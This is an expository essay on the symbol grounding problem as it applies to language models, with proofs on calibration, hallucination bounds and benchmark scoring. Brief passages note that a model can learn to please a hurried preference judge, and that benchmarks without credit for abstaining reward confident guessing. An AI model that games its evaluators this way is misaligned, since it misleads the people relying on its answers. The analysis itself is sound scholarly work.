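Davidson's learner and teacher could both see the cormorant they were talking about. A language model that learns only from text never encounters a bird, only sentences that people have written about birds. Whether its states and sentences can still be about birds is a new form of a problem that philosophers first raised about programs that did not learn.

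### A dictionary in an unknown language

Early AI programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. A program might contain the symbols ZEBRA, HORSE and STRIPES, but its rules applied only to their shapes, so it would have run the same way with X, Y and Z in their place. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how such symbols could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

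Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with a dictionary. Suppose a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. It can look up a string of characters, find other strings, and look those up too. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, because the system only gets from characters to more characters and never reaches what they refer to, such as a horse.

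Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to learned sensory categories. The system would need iconic representations, which preserve the shape of what reaches its senses, and categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one category from another. Once it could pick out horses and stripes, it could attach a name to each category and learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes. It might then recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Harnad thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the categories, so his solution depends partly on learning from error.

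The wolf classifier, which relied on snow, shows why a learned sensory category may not be enough to settle what a symbol refers to. If engineers attached the classifier's output to the symbol WOLF in a larger program, the symbol would have a sensory basis, but it would still be unclear whether it referred to wolves or snow. Harnad could reply that the classifier has not learned the category, because it cannot recognise a wolf on grass. This reply is reasonable, but it makes grounding depend on what a system can do with the things its words name, and a system that only processes text can do nothing with them.

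### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how each castaway will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

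Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey. In their thought experiment, an octopus intercepts signals between two castaways. When one castaway writes "Bring coconuts," she wants the other to bring certain objects, but the octopus has no access to the coconuts or to what she wants. Bender and Koller thought it hopeless to reconstruct intents from the signals alone. They predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away while posing as one of the castaways, for instance when the other asked how to build a coconut catapult.

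The prediction now looks wrong. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that language models can refer to the world. They note that these models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the substitution. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing beyond what the castaways read into them.

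Without the prediction, the argument rests mainly on its definition of meaning. If an expression has meaning only through its link to an intent, then a system without intents cannot mean anything by its output, however good its predictions are. But the octopus is not really such a system, because it is a clever animal that presumably sends its messages for some purpose, perhaps to keep the castaways talking. It does seem to lack any intent about coconuts, but whether it could have one depends on whether any of its states are about coconuts, which was the point in dispute. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore set communicative intent aside and ask about internal states first.

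### Five relations called grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch or the movement of a kick |
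| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of what one of them said | Asking somebody to repeat a garbled remark |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | A medical program that looks up symptoms in its list of rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations only with more representations. Linking "football" to an inner image of a pitch does not explain how the image comes to be about pitches. Speakers who settle on a common use of a word already have thoughts for the word to express, and the entries in a medical program's rules need a meaning as much as the question does. In their 2023 draft, they add that indefinitely many networks of words could be internally coherent, so something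 other than coherence must determine which network fits our world. They make an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow, so a language model could already use "and" with its ordinary meaning.

This argument applies to Harnad's proposed solution as well as to language models, because sensory categories are also representations. It also limits what a model's skill at inference can show. That skill makes the model similar to a speaker as Brandom describes one, but inferring "coloured" from "red" shows relational grounding at most.

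### Information and selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for referential grounding from theories of selected function. A system's internal states must stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to the world, and they must have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything or have any conception of truth, so of the four questions that opened this inquiry, they answer only the one about content.

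Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the condition about information fairly easy to meet. People write about what they see and do, so text carries information about the world. Even word order can reflect events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order in which things happened. A model is connected to the world through other people, as humans often are. Most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain of communication.

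Information about the world can survive the extra step of passing through a reporter. Suppose it rains on half of all days, a reporter gets the weather right on 90 percent of days, a state in a model matches the report on 90 percent of days, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The state then matches the weather whenever both steps are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent of days. The state therefore carries information about rain, even though the model cannot observe it.

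Correlations of this kind are everywhere, as the thermometer and the tree rings showed, so whether a model refers to the world depends mostly on the condition about selection. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next word, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also give it what they call ultimate functions, whose success depends on the world outside the text.

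Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is preference training. Judges might compare pairs of answers purely for factual accuracy, and engineers might then use the results for direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. This training makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. In their view, internal states that help to produce accurate answers then persist because they carry information about the facts, and so they acquire the function of carrying it. When the model gets something wrong, the state has failed at this function and so misrepresents the facts.

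The formula for the method makes the judge's position clear. For each pair the loss is

−ln [1/(1 + e^(−βd))]

where d measures how far training has already moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with where it started, and β is a constant. Before the first step d is 0, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the question is which city is the capital of Australia, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the judge picked. A mistaken judge produces an update of the same size in the opposite direction. As with the mislabelled wolf, only the choice enters the arithmetic.

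This does not refute the argument, because a selected function depends on why a state persisted, not on what the update formula contains. If judges usually look up the facts, then the accuracy of the answers helps explain their choices, and those choices explain which states survived. But suppose the judges picked the accurate answer in 85 pairs out of 100. They presumably picked the answer they believed was more accurate in all 100, so the record fits selection for matching the judges' beliefs better than selection for matching the facts. The frog and the wolf classifier raised the same difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that metaphysical worries about such indeterminacy are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. They may be right about frogs, but here the alternatives differ in practice, because a model can learn to produce whatever a hurried judge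 will accept.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure that does not explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and content are separate. A simple animal can have states that mean something, while a much more capable system might have none. This seems correct, but some of the oddity remains. A model that reliably answers "Canberra" before preference training may use almost the same internal state to do so afterwards, yet on their main argument the state acquires its content during that training.

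They accept consequences of this sort, including that a network with lucky random weights, like the swampman, would represent nothing. They also imagine a model that has only been trained to predict text but happens to have the same weights as one that has also had preference training. It would have whatever content pretraining can provide and no more. So on this theory, nobody could tell what a model represents from its weights and answers without also knowing how it was trained.

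### What prediction alone might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough for a model to refer to the world. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by inferring the situation and predicting from that.

Suppose stories mention that a key is in one of five rooms, and each room has 200 possible openings that place the key there and 200 possible later sentences that depend on its being there. A table that paired every opening with every suitable continuation would need 5 × 200 × 200, or 200,000, entries. A model that first maps each opening to a room, and then the room to a continuation, needs 5 × 200 entries for each step, or 2,000 in all. Minimising next-word loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing text, and a state that stands for the room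 compresses these stories well.

Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Othello-GPT as evidence that networks do develop such states. This network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal record of the board. They also mention tasks set up by a prompt. A model given a few colour words and the numbers that screens use to display them can often supply the numbers for "cyan". Whether it succeeds depends on a fact about cyan, but this standard of success lasts only as long as the prompt, and the model's weights don't change.

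They expect pretraining to produce content about the world only in limited domains. Othello has fixed pieces, a fixed board and exact rules, which conversation lacks. In the story of the key, a state for the room helps the model predict the text just as much if the story is fiction and the room doesn't exist. It also helps if the narrator is lying, provided that later sentences keep to the lie. The argument from compression therefore gives a good reason to expect states that track what a text describes, but a weaker reason to think that their function is to track what is true.

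### Recording every sensation

The 2023 draft uses a thought experiment to separate sensory data from reference, since cameras or a body might seem to fix the problem. In it, a brain implant called a sensorigraph records everything a person senses and every movement she makes. Millions of people wear one from birth. Engineers cut the recordings into short clips, perhaps five seconds long, and train a network to predict the next clip from the earlier ones. The network could then produce speech and also continue a recording with sights, sounds and movements that nobody could tell from a real person's.

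The network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it would be in much the same position as a language model. Both predict the next item in a record that people produced by dealing with the world, without dealing with the world themselves. If predicting recorded text does not give a system states that are about coconuts, it is hard to see why predicting recorded sensations would. The recordings contain much more information about coconuts than text does, but the draft treats this as a difference of degree.

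The example counts against the view that adding pictures is enough. It less clearly helps the case for language models, since a reader who was sure that the octopus means nothing might conclude the same about the sensorigraph network.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, whether a system that uses images or a body can refer to the world depends on how it was trained. They consider CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with their captions, a poor candidate because nothing in the matching task clearly rewards it for tracking more than the match. SayCan used a language model to break an instruction such as fetching a drink into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the model's states gained no new content. RT-2, by contrast, learned to control a robot from examples of actions that achieved a goal. In a blog post published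 after the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière cited newer systems of the same kind, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, as cases in which training preserves some states because those states help the system change the world in a particular way.

A reader of that post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how this differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which people also tune until it guides a machine successfully. On the theory as stated, the difference may only be one of complexity. A controller's setting would count as referentially grounded if someone selected it for the information it carried about something such as the temperature of a furnace. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they already attribute content to cells in the visual cortex that detect edges and understand nothing. But it shows that referential grounding amounts to little by itself, since such a controller, like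 the thermostat above the lamp, could not treat its own inaccuracy as a fault.

### Maps that fit too many places

Another route to reference is the arrangement of a model's states. People use "red" and "orange" in similar contexts more often than "red" and "green", and a model that learns from these patterns places the vectors for red and orange closer together. The 2023 draft collects evidence that such arrangements match parts of the world. Researchers recovered the coordinates of cities from language models' vectors with better-than-chance accuracy, and larger models did better. GPT-3 learned to use "left", "right" and the points of the compass in a small world made of text characters, and could still do so when researchers rotated that world. Another group compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images, and found that a linear rule could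 map the vectors of one kind of model onto those of the other.

These results are surprising if text contains nothing but form. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the results establish reference, because matches of structure are too easy to find. Suppose a model has four vectors arranged in a ring, so that each has two neighbours. The ring matches the four points of the compass, but it also matches the four seasons. Even if we know that the vectors concern the compass, their arrangement doesn't determine which one means north. We can assign the first vector to any of the four points and go round in either direction, so there are eight assignments that keep the same neighbours.

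A larger structure would leave fewer assignments of this kind, but the general difficulty would remain because it does not depend on symmetry. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if we may pick any relations we like among a set of things, then any set with enough members has whatever structure we are looking for. For example, a map of Paris matches the streets of Paris, but it also matches the grains in a handful of sand if we pick relations among the grains to fit the map.

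A defender of structural correspondence can answer that a match counts only if the model uses it, as Shea's theory and others like it require. Suppose researchers shifted the vector for Lisbon to where an eastern city would be, and the model then gave Lisbon a later local time and a shorter flight to Warsaw. This would show that the model relies on the distances between its vectors when it answers questions about distances between cities. The contrived match with grains of sand would explain nothing about the model's answers. Use would also distinguish the compass from the seasons, because a vector that affects sentences about routes and not sentences about harvests is being used to represent compass directions.

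This is a much better argument than one from similarity alone, and unlike an account based on history, it lets researchers test for content by experiment. But the experiment cannot easily show whether the vectors correspond to the actual positions of the cities or to the positions that people's writing implies. If most writers believed that Lisbon was further east than it is, the model's vectors would probably reflect the same error, and the experiment would come out the same way. Someone could then interpret the vectors either as representing Europe inaccurately or as accurately representing what people write about it.

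### Whether the connection has to be the system's own

Harnad (2023) replied to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *Vector Grounding?* soon after they circulated their draft. By his own account he only skimmed the paper, and he responded mainly to its abstract. He agreed that the problem concerns the connection between words and the things they refer to. For him, however, a word is directly grounded only if its user can recognise and handle those things, as he can with apples, and a language model can do neither.

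Harnad also explained why testimony does not help. Most words do not need direct grounding, because we can learn them from definitions. He and his colleagues had analysed dictionaries and found that about 1,000 words were enough to define all the rest, but those 1,000 must get their meaning some other way. He argued that a blind person can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people because she has enough direct experience to understand the words they use. On this view, the comparison with uranium fails. Someone who has only read about uranium has still handled metal, felt heat and been ill, while a language model has only more words to explain "metal", "heat" and "ill".

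Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the human case, but deny that it is the relevant one. In their view, Harnad's problem was whether a system's states have meaning independently of an interpreter, and it doesn't matter whether they got that meaning partly through other people's meaningful states. But Harnad also asks whether words mean anything to the model, and says he does not know what "intrinsic meaning" is. A state in a visual cell can be about an edge without meaning anything to the cell. So Harnad may be right that words mean nothing to a language model, even if some of its states have content in the thinner sense of being about something.

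The philosopher Florin Cojocariu disputes the thinner claim in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026). Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that theories of selected function do not extend to language models. These theories became credible by explaining animals without language, whose states evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects a language model's states for linguistic adequacy. On Cojocariu's account, the human raters are the ones connected with the world, and the model has only a derived connection through them. Its causal link to the things it writes about is distant and historical, unlike a frog's close contact with a fly.

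Borrowing alone does not seem to be the problem. If a shepherd breeds only from dogs that herd well, a young dog has its instincts because its ancestors satisfied a person, but its state can still be about where the sheep are. The shepherd's approval depended on whether the dogs had gathered real sheep, just as a careful judge's approval depends on whether Canberra is really the capital. The dog, unlike the model, has the sheep in front of it. Each time it herds, the sheep affect its state directly and its success depends on them. Cojocariu's argument is stronger on this point, which probably matters more for states about passing events than for those about settled facts. Nobody needs to be in Canberra to think about it, but a model without current input can hardly keep track of whether it is raining there.

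Cojocariu holds that grounding is an organism's lived encounter with a world that matters to it, and that it begins without any representation. If so, no test conducted in language could distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. Coelho Mollo and Millière's view has a similar consequence, because they think two models with the same weights could differ in content. On both views, conversation with a model is therefore weak evidence about whether it refers. Coelho Mollo and Millière would look instead at how the model was trained, while Cojocariu would point to its lack of a life.

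### Words that already have a reference

A language model's words might refer to things in the world even if nothing inside the model does. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on the view, which Kripke defended for names, that reference depends largely on a word's history and not on what its user knows. Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, and they are wrong, because Richard Dedekind discovered them first. When they say "Peano" they still refer to Peano, not Dedekind, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind too, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

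This answers the octopus example differently than the argument about selection does. The octopus never needed to work out which signals go with coconuts, because the castaways already used those signals to refer to coconuts. This answer also separates reference from accuracy, so a model could refer to Peano even if what it wrote about him was wrong. But Kripke added a condition that poses a problem for language models. To keep a name's old reference, a speaker must intend to use it as the people she got it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not use it to refer to the emperor.

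Those who think that literal meaning requires intention can argue that language models' outputs are meaningless. On their view, a string of words has its literal meaning only if whoever produces it intends at least to use the words as others do. They can add that language models have no such intention, so their outputs are like a sentence that ants happen to trace in sand. A reader can interpret that sentence, and even learn something from it, although the ants said nothing.

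The comparison with ants is unfair in one respect. Ants would produce the sentence by chance, while a model produces "Canberra" because people have used that word for Canberra. A defender of inherited reference could say that this dependence ties the new use to the old ones, as intention does for human speakers. It is hard to settle whether it does with examples, because we usually learn how someone intends a name from how she uses it, and a model's use of "Napoleon" fits the emperor and not the aardvark. Even if the argument from intention succeeds, it shows only that a model's sentences lack literal meaning. Some of the model's states could still have content, since the edge-detecting cells have content without having intentions.

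In a 2024 paper on whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald consider the more modest view that a model is a cultural technology, like a printing press, whose text derives its meaning from what people originally wrote. They argue that this can hold even for new sentences, which may inherit their meaning from the old text. A new name for a new thing is harder to explain this way. Suppose a user describes a fault that has just appeared in her program, and the model calls it "the Tuesday leak" and goes on to discuss it. Nobody had used that name for that fault before, so there is no earlier reference to inherit.

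Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we could explain such cases if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. On an interpretationist view, a system has these attitudes if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious. A critic might reply that the name refers only once the user adopts it. That is plausible when the user reads the answer, but less so when a program acts on the model's output and no person sees the name.

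The easiest positive answer to accept is that a model's words inherit their reference from human use, but this answer does the least to connect learning from error with truth. If "Canberra" in a model's output refers to the city because of how people have used the word, then the model's sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would be false. The error signal determines which sentence the model produces, but it contributes nothing to what either sentence means, because people had already settled that.

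### What a next-word error selects for

The arguments about internal states depend on why pretraining preserves those states. It might preserve them because they carry information about the world, or about which text is appropriate in a given context. If the second explanation is right, a model that writes "Sydney" after a confused tourist's remarks has accurately represented its subject, which is what a confused tourist would write.

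The strength of the correlations seems to favour the second description. In the example of the weather reports, the model's state matched the reports on 90 percent of days and the weather on only 82 percent. This illustrates a general result in information theory, that if the world affects a model only through text, the model's states can never carry more information about the world than about the text. But the senses have the same limit. A rat's brain cannot carry more information about a piece of food than about the pattern of light and smell that reaches the rat. Most theories of content still allow the rat to represent food, because food kept its ancestors alive and the light and smell alone would not have.

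A next-word predictor is trained to match its text, even where the text is wrong. Suppose that, in some context, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 80 percent of the time and "Sydney" 20 percent. A model that gives the two words those probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives "Canberra" 99 percent and "Sydney" 1 percent has an average loss of 0.93, even though Canberra is the correct answer. Training therefore moves the second model towards the first, lowering the probability it gives to the correct answer.

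Defenders of content about the world can reply that an explanation of the model's success would be incomplete without Canberra, just as an explanation of the farmer's gate would be incomplete without wolves. People write "Canberra" so often because it is the capital, and a model that registers this fact can predict maps, timetables and parliamentary reports that it has never seen. To predict what the tourist will write, it needs the same fact and a sense of how much tourists know. Opponents can accept all of this and still deny that it fixes the function. Closing the gate was useful only when there were wolves, but correctly predicting a sentence that somebody wrote is rewarded equally whether the sentence is true or false.

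Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the states may be about something for which people have no word. Training might preserve a state because it tracks a mixture of how things are, who is writing and what readers expect, which the model might not need to separate. Such a state would have a correctness condition, but we could not express it with a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital." Preference training by judges who check the facts would encourage the model to separate how things are from the other two. So would a verifier reward, because whether a program passes its test does not depend on what anyone has written about it.

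## Proofs about what minimising error does and does not guarantee

Philosophers disagree about what next-word training selects for, partly because they disagree about how to explain a model's success. A mathematician can ask the narrower question of what a system would have to be like if it made its error as small as possible. This question has exact answers, but each depends on assumptions that real training may not meet.

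### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster states a probability p of rain each day. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between p and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. She scores (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability of rain is q, her expected score is

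q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying this out gives q − 2qp + p², which we can rewrite as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on what she states, and the first is smallest when p = q, so on average she can do no better than to state the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Some measures of error that look sensible are not proper. Suppose the score were the plain distance between p and the outcome, and the true probability of rain were 0.7. Stating 0.7 would give an expected score of 0.42, but stating 1 would give 0.3, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

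A proper score does not guarantee that the forecaster knows much. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who states 0.5 every morning is right about the long-run frequency and has an expected score of 0.25. Someone who can tell the days with a 90 percent chance of rain from those with a 10 percent chance scores 0.09 on average. Telling the days apart improves her score, but she needs evidence to do it.

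The derivation also assumes that the outcome in the formula is the event she is forecasting. If her forecasts are scored against a town rain gauge that sits next to a lawn sprinkler, q is the probability that the gauge will register rain, and the forecaster with the best possible score has learned to predict the gauge's readings. Training with labels meets this assumption only to the extent that the labels are correct.

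### The best predictor of mistaken text

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is proper too. With two possible outcomes, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is (p − q)/[p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. The same holds with many possible continuations.

Suppose 70 percent of the documents that state how much of their brains people use give the false answer "a tenth", and the rest give the true answer "all of it". As with Canberra and Sydney, the best predictor matches the proportions in the text, so it gives the false answer a probability of 0.7. Its average loss is 0.61. More text of the same kind, or a larger network, would only bring a model's probability for the false answer closer to 0.7.

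But a language model predicts each answer from the words before it, and the result applies to each context separately. Suppose three quarters of the documents are casual web pages, 90 percent of which give the false answer, and one quarter are neurology textbooks, 10 percent of which do. The overall share is still 70 percent. The best predictor now gives the false answer a probability of 0.9 on a web page and 0.1 in a textbook, which lowers its average loss to 0.33. So the loss rewards a model for distinguishing good sources from bad ones if the text shows the difference, but not for preferring the good ones, because correctly predicting a web page's mistake lowers the loss just as much as correctly predicting a textbook's true answer.

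All this describes a model that matches the distribution of its training text exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that an exact match would take too much data to be practical. Real models match the distribution closely enough to reproduce common errors in the text. Kalai and colleagues add that later training, such as preference training, reduces some of these errors, including popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

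### False statements from true text

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that under certain conditions a model trained only on true text would still write some false statements.

They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write err for the probability that the model generates an error. They then compare generating statements with an easier task, judging them. Half of the examples in this task are true statements from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the fraction of examples that this judge gets wrong, then

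err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the true text that those statements make up.

To illustrate the bound, suppose a model has learned the names of 1,000 people, and the text mentions their birthdays equally often and always correctly. There are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. The training sample includes the birthdays of only 800 of the people.

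A well-calibrated model gives each of the 800 birthdays in its training data a probability of 0.001. It has no information about the other 200 people's birthdays, so it spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over their 73,000 possible birthdays, giving each a probability of 1 in 365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 are a fifth of the true examples, which are half of all examples, so err_iiv is 0.1. Since δ is 0 and |V|/|E| is about 0.003, the model must generate false birthdays at least 19.7 percent of the time. The actual rate is 19.9 percent.

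The general proof is mostly counting. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. If the judge rejects some true statements, a calibrated model must still give all the rejected statements together a probability close to their share of the text. Most of the rejected statements are errors, so most of that probability goes to errors.

The result therefore depends on the assumption that the model is calibrated. The model could avoid every error by naming only the 800 birthdays it has seen. But it would then give these a total probability of 1, although they make up only 0.8 of the text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. The model's loss would be infinite as soon as one of the other 200 birthdays appeared.

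Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If the statements above the threshold had too much probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, and gradient descent should find such a simple improvement. As evidence, they cite GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning. The argument does not apply to training after pretraining, which no longer minimises cross-entropy on text. They also point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which otherwise replied "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. The bound makes false statements inevitable only for a system whose probabilities fit the text, and only when the text leaves facts unsettled.

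Birthdays suit the argument because one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already related the error rate on such facts to the number that appear only once in training. Kalai and Vempala built on Alan Turing's idea that the fraction of observations made exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect a calibrated model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

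The precise bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also subtracts a term that depends on the number N of training examples, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. With a million examples it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent, and with 100 million at least about 18 percent. The bounds assume that the training text contains no errors. This is unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect real text to make the error rate higher.

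In another theoretical setting, called generation in the limit, an algorithm sees more and more valid sentences of an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones. It succeeds if it eventually stops making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that an algorithm can do this for any countable collection of possible languages, but prove that for some larger collections it has to keep making errors. The result for countable collections is more encouraging than the result about birthdays, largely because the algorithm can keep to safe sentences and doesn't have to reproduce how often each sentence occurs.

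### Why guessing pays

Preference training or verifier rewards could in principle teach a model to admit that it does not know a birthday, but whether they do depends on how answers are scored. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c, and abstaining scores 0, so a test-taker who wants to maximise their expected score should always guess. Even a random birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

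In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. They also examined ten widely used benchmarks, the tests on which developers compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

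c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95 percent sure expects 0.5 points from answering, and one that is 80 percent sure expects to lose 1 point, so it should abstain.

This argument assumes that the model maximises its expected score. A benchmark result is not itself an error signal, so Kalai and colleagues also need the plausible but unproven claim that developers shape their models to do well on benchmarks. The mathematics applies more directly to training with a pass-or-fail verifier reward, which gives a model no reason to abstain. Engineers can change this by also rewarding well-calibrated confidence with a proper scoring rule. Even without that change, the pass-or-fail reward favours true answers over false ones when the verifier is right, but it rewards a lucky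 guess as much as a well-founded answer.

### What assertions reveal about meaning

These results take for granted that the statements in a text mean something. Other proofs concern how much of that meaning a learner could recover from the text alone. Bender and Koller, who devised the octopus thought experiment, also argued that nobody could learn what programs do by reading only their code. One reply was that programmers write assertions into their code, such as a line stating that x equals 3, and these are usually true, so a learner could use them as clues to what the expressions mean.

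Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied an idealised version of this reply in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answer is always correct. It succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a fixed procedure can use any two representations to determine, for every context, whether the expressions have the same value.

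This is possible if the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In arithmetic, "2+2" always has the value 4. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shorter ones first, until it finds one with the same value as "2+2". If that string is "4", it represents "2+2" by the position of "4" in the list. It will represent "1+3" by the same position, so it can tell that the two expressions are equal.

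Programming languages usually let a name have different values in different places, and then the method can fail. Merrill and colleagues consider a family of languages that differ only in the value of a symbol M, which is infinity in one language and a whole number in each of the others. Programs in these languages contain the test "n < M" for different numbers n. The learner can ask whether the test is true for any n, but it must stop after finitely many questions. Suppose M is infinite and the largest n it asks about is 1,000. Every answer is yes, as it would be if M were 1,001. The learner must therefore represent the test the same way in both languages, although for n = 2,000 the test is true in the first and false in the second.

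Kripke's example of quaddition has the same structure, since finitely many sums are also compatible with different functions. Both depend on requiring the learner to be right in infinitely many cases. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a known maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For a maximum of a million, this takes about 20 questions. Their definition also allows no mistakes, a standard that people do not meet either. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

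The positive theorem also has limits, because real training does not give a model a perfect source of answers to its questions. Some evidence suggests that this matters little in simple cases. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that language models trained on expressions from a strongly transparent language of propositional logic could consistently compare and evaluate those expressions. But even a perfect learner would only know which expressions have the same value. It could represent "2+2" and "4" by the same position in a list without anything connecting that position to the number four.

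A second set of theorems concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, start with speakers who always pick at random, with equal probability, from the sentences they believe. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, then x entails y exactly when

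p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose speakers are equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two cats, and can say only three things: "John has at least two cats" (x), "John has at least one cat" (y), and "Cats are cats". Only a speaker who believes that John has two cats can say x, and she believes all three sentences and is equally likely to say each. So p(xy) and p(xx) are both 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27, and the test correctly shows that x entails y. p(yx) is also 1/27, but p(yy) is 13/108, because someone who believes that John has one cat can say y twice but cannot say x. Since p(yx) and p(yy) differ, y does not entail x.

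People do not really talk like this, so Merrill and colleagues also consider speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought that cooperative speakers do. Once such a speaker has said x, adding a sentence that x entails would tell the listener nothing new, and would be as pointless as repeating a sentence. If p(x$) is the probability that the text is x and nothing more, x entails y exactly when

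p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$)

An ideal model of such text would contain all these probabilities, so anyone with access to them could work out which sentences entail which. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) states that if judging entailment fully captures semantics, next-word prediction would then be enough in principle to infer semantics.

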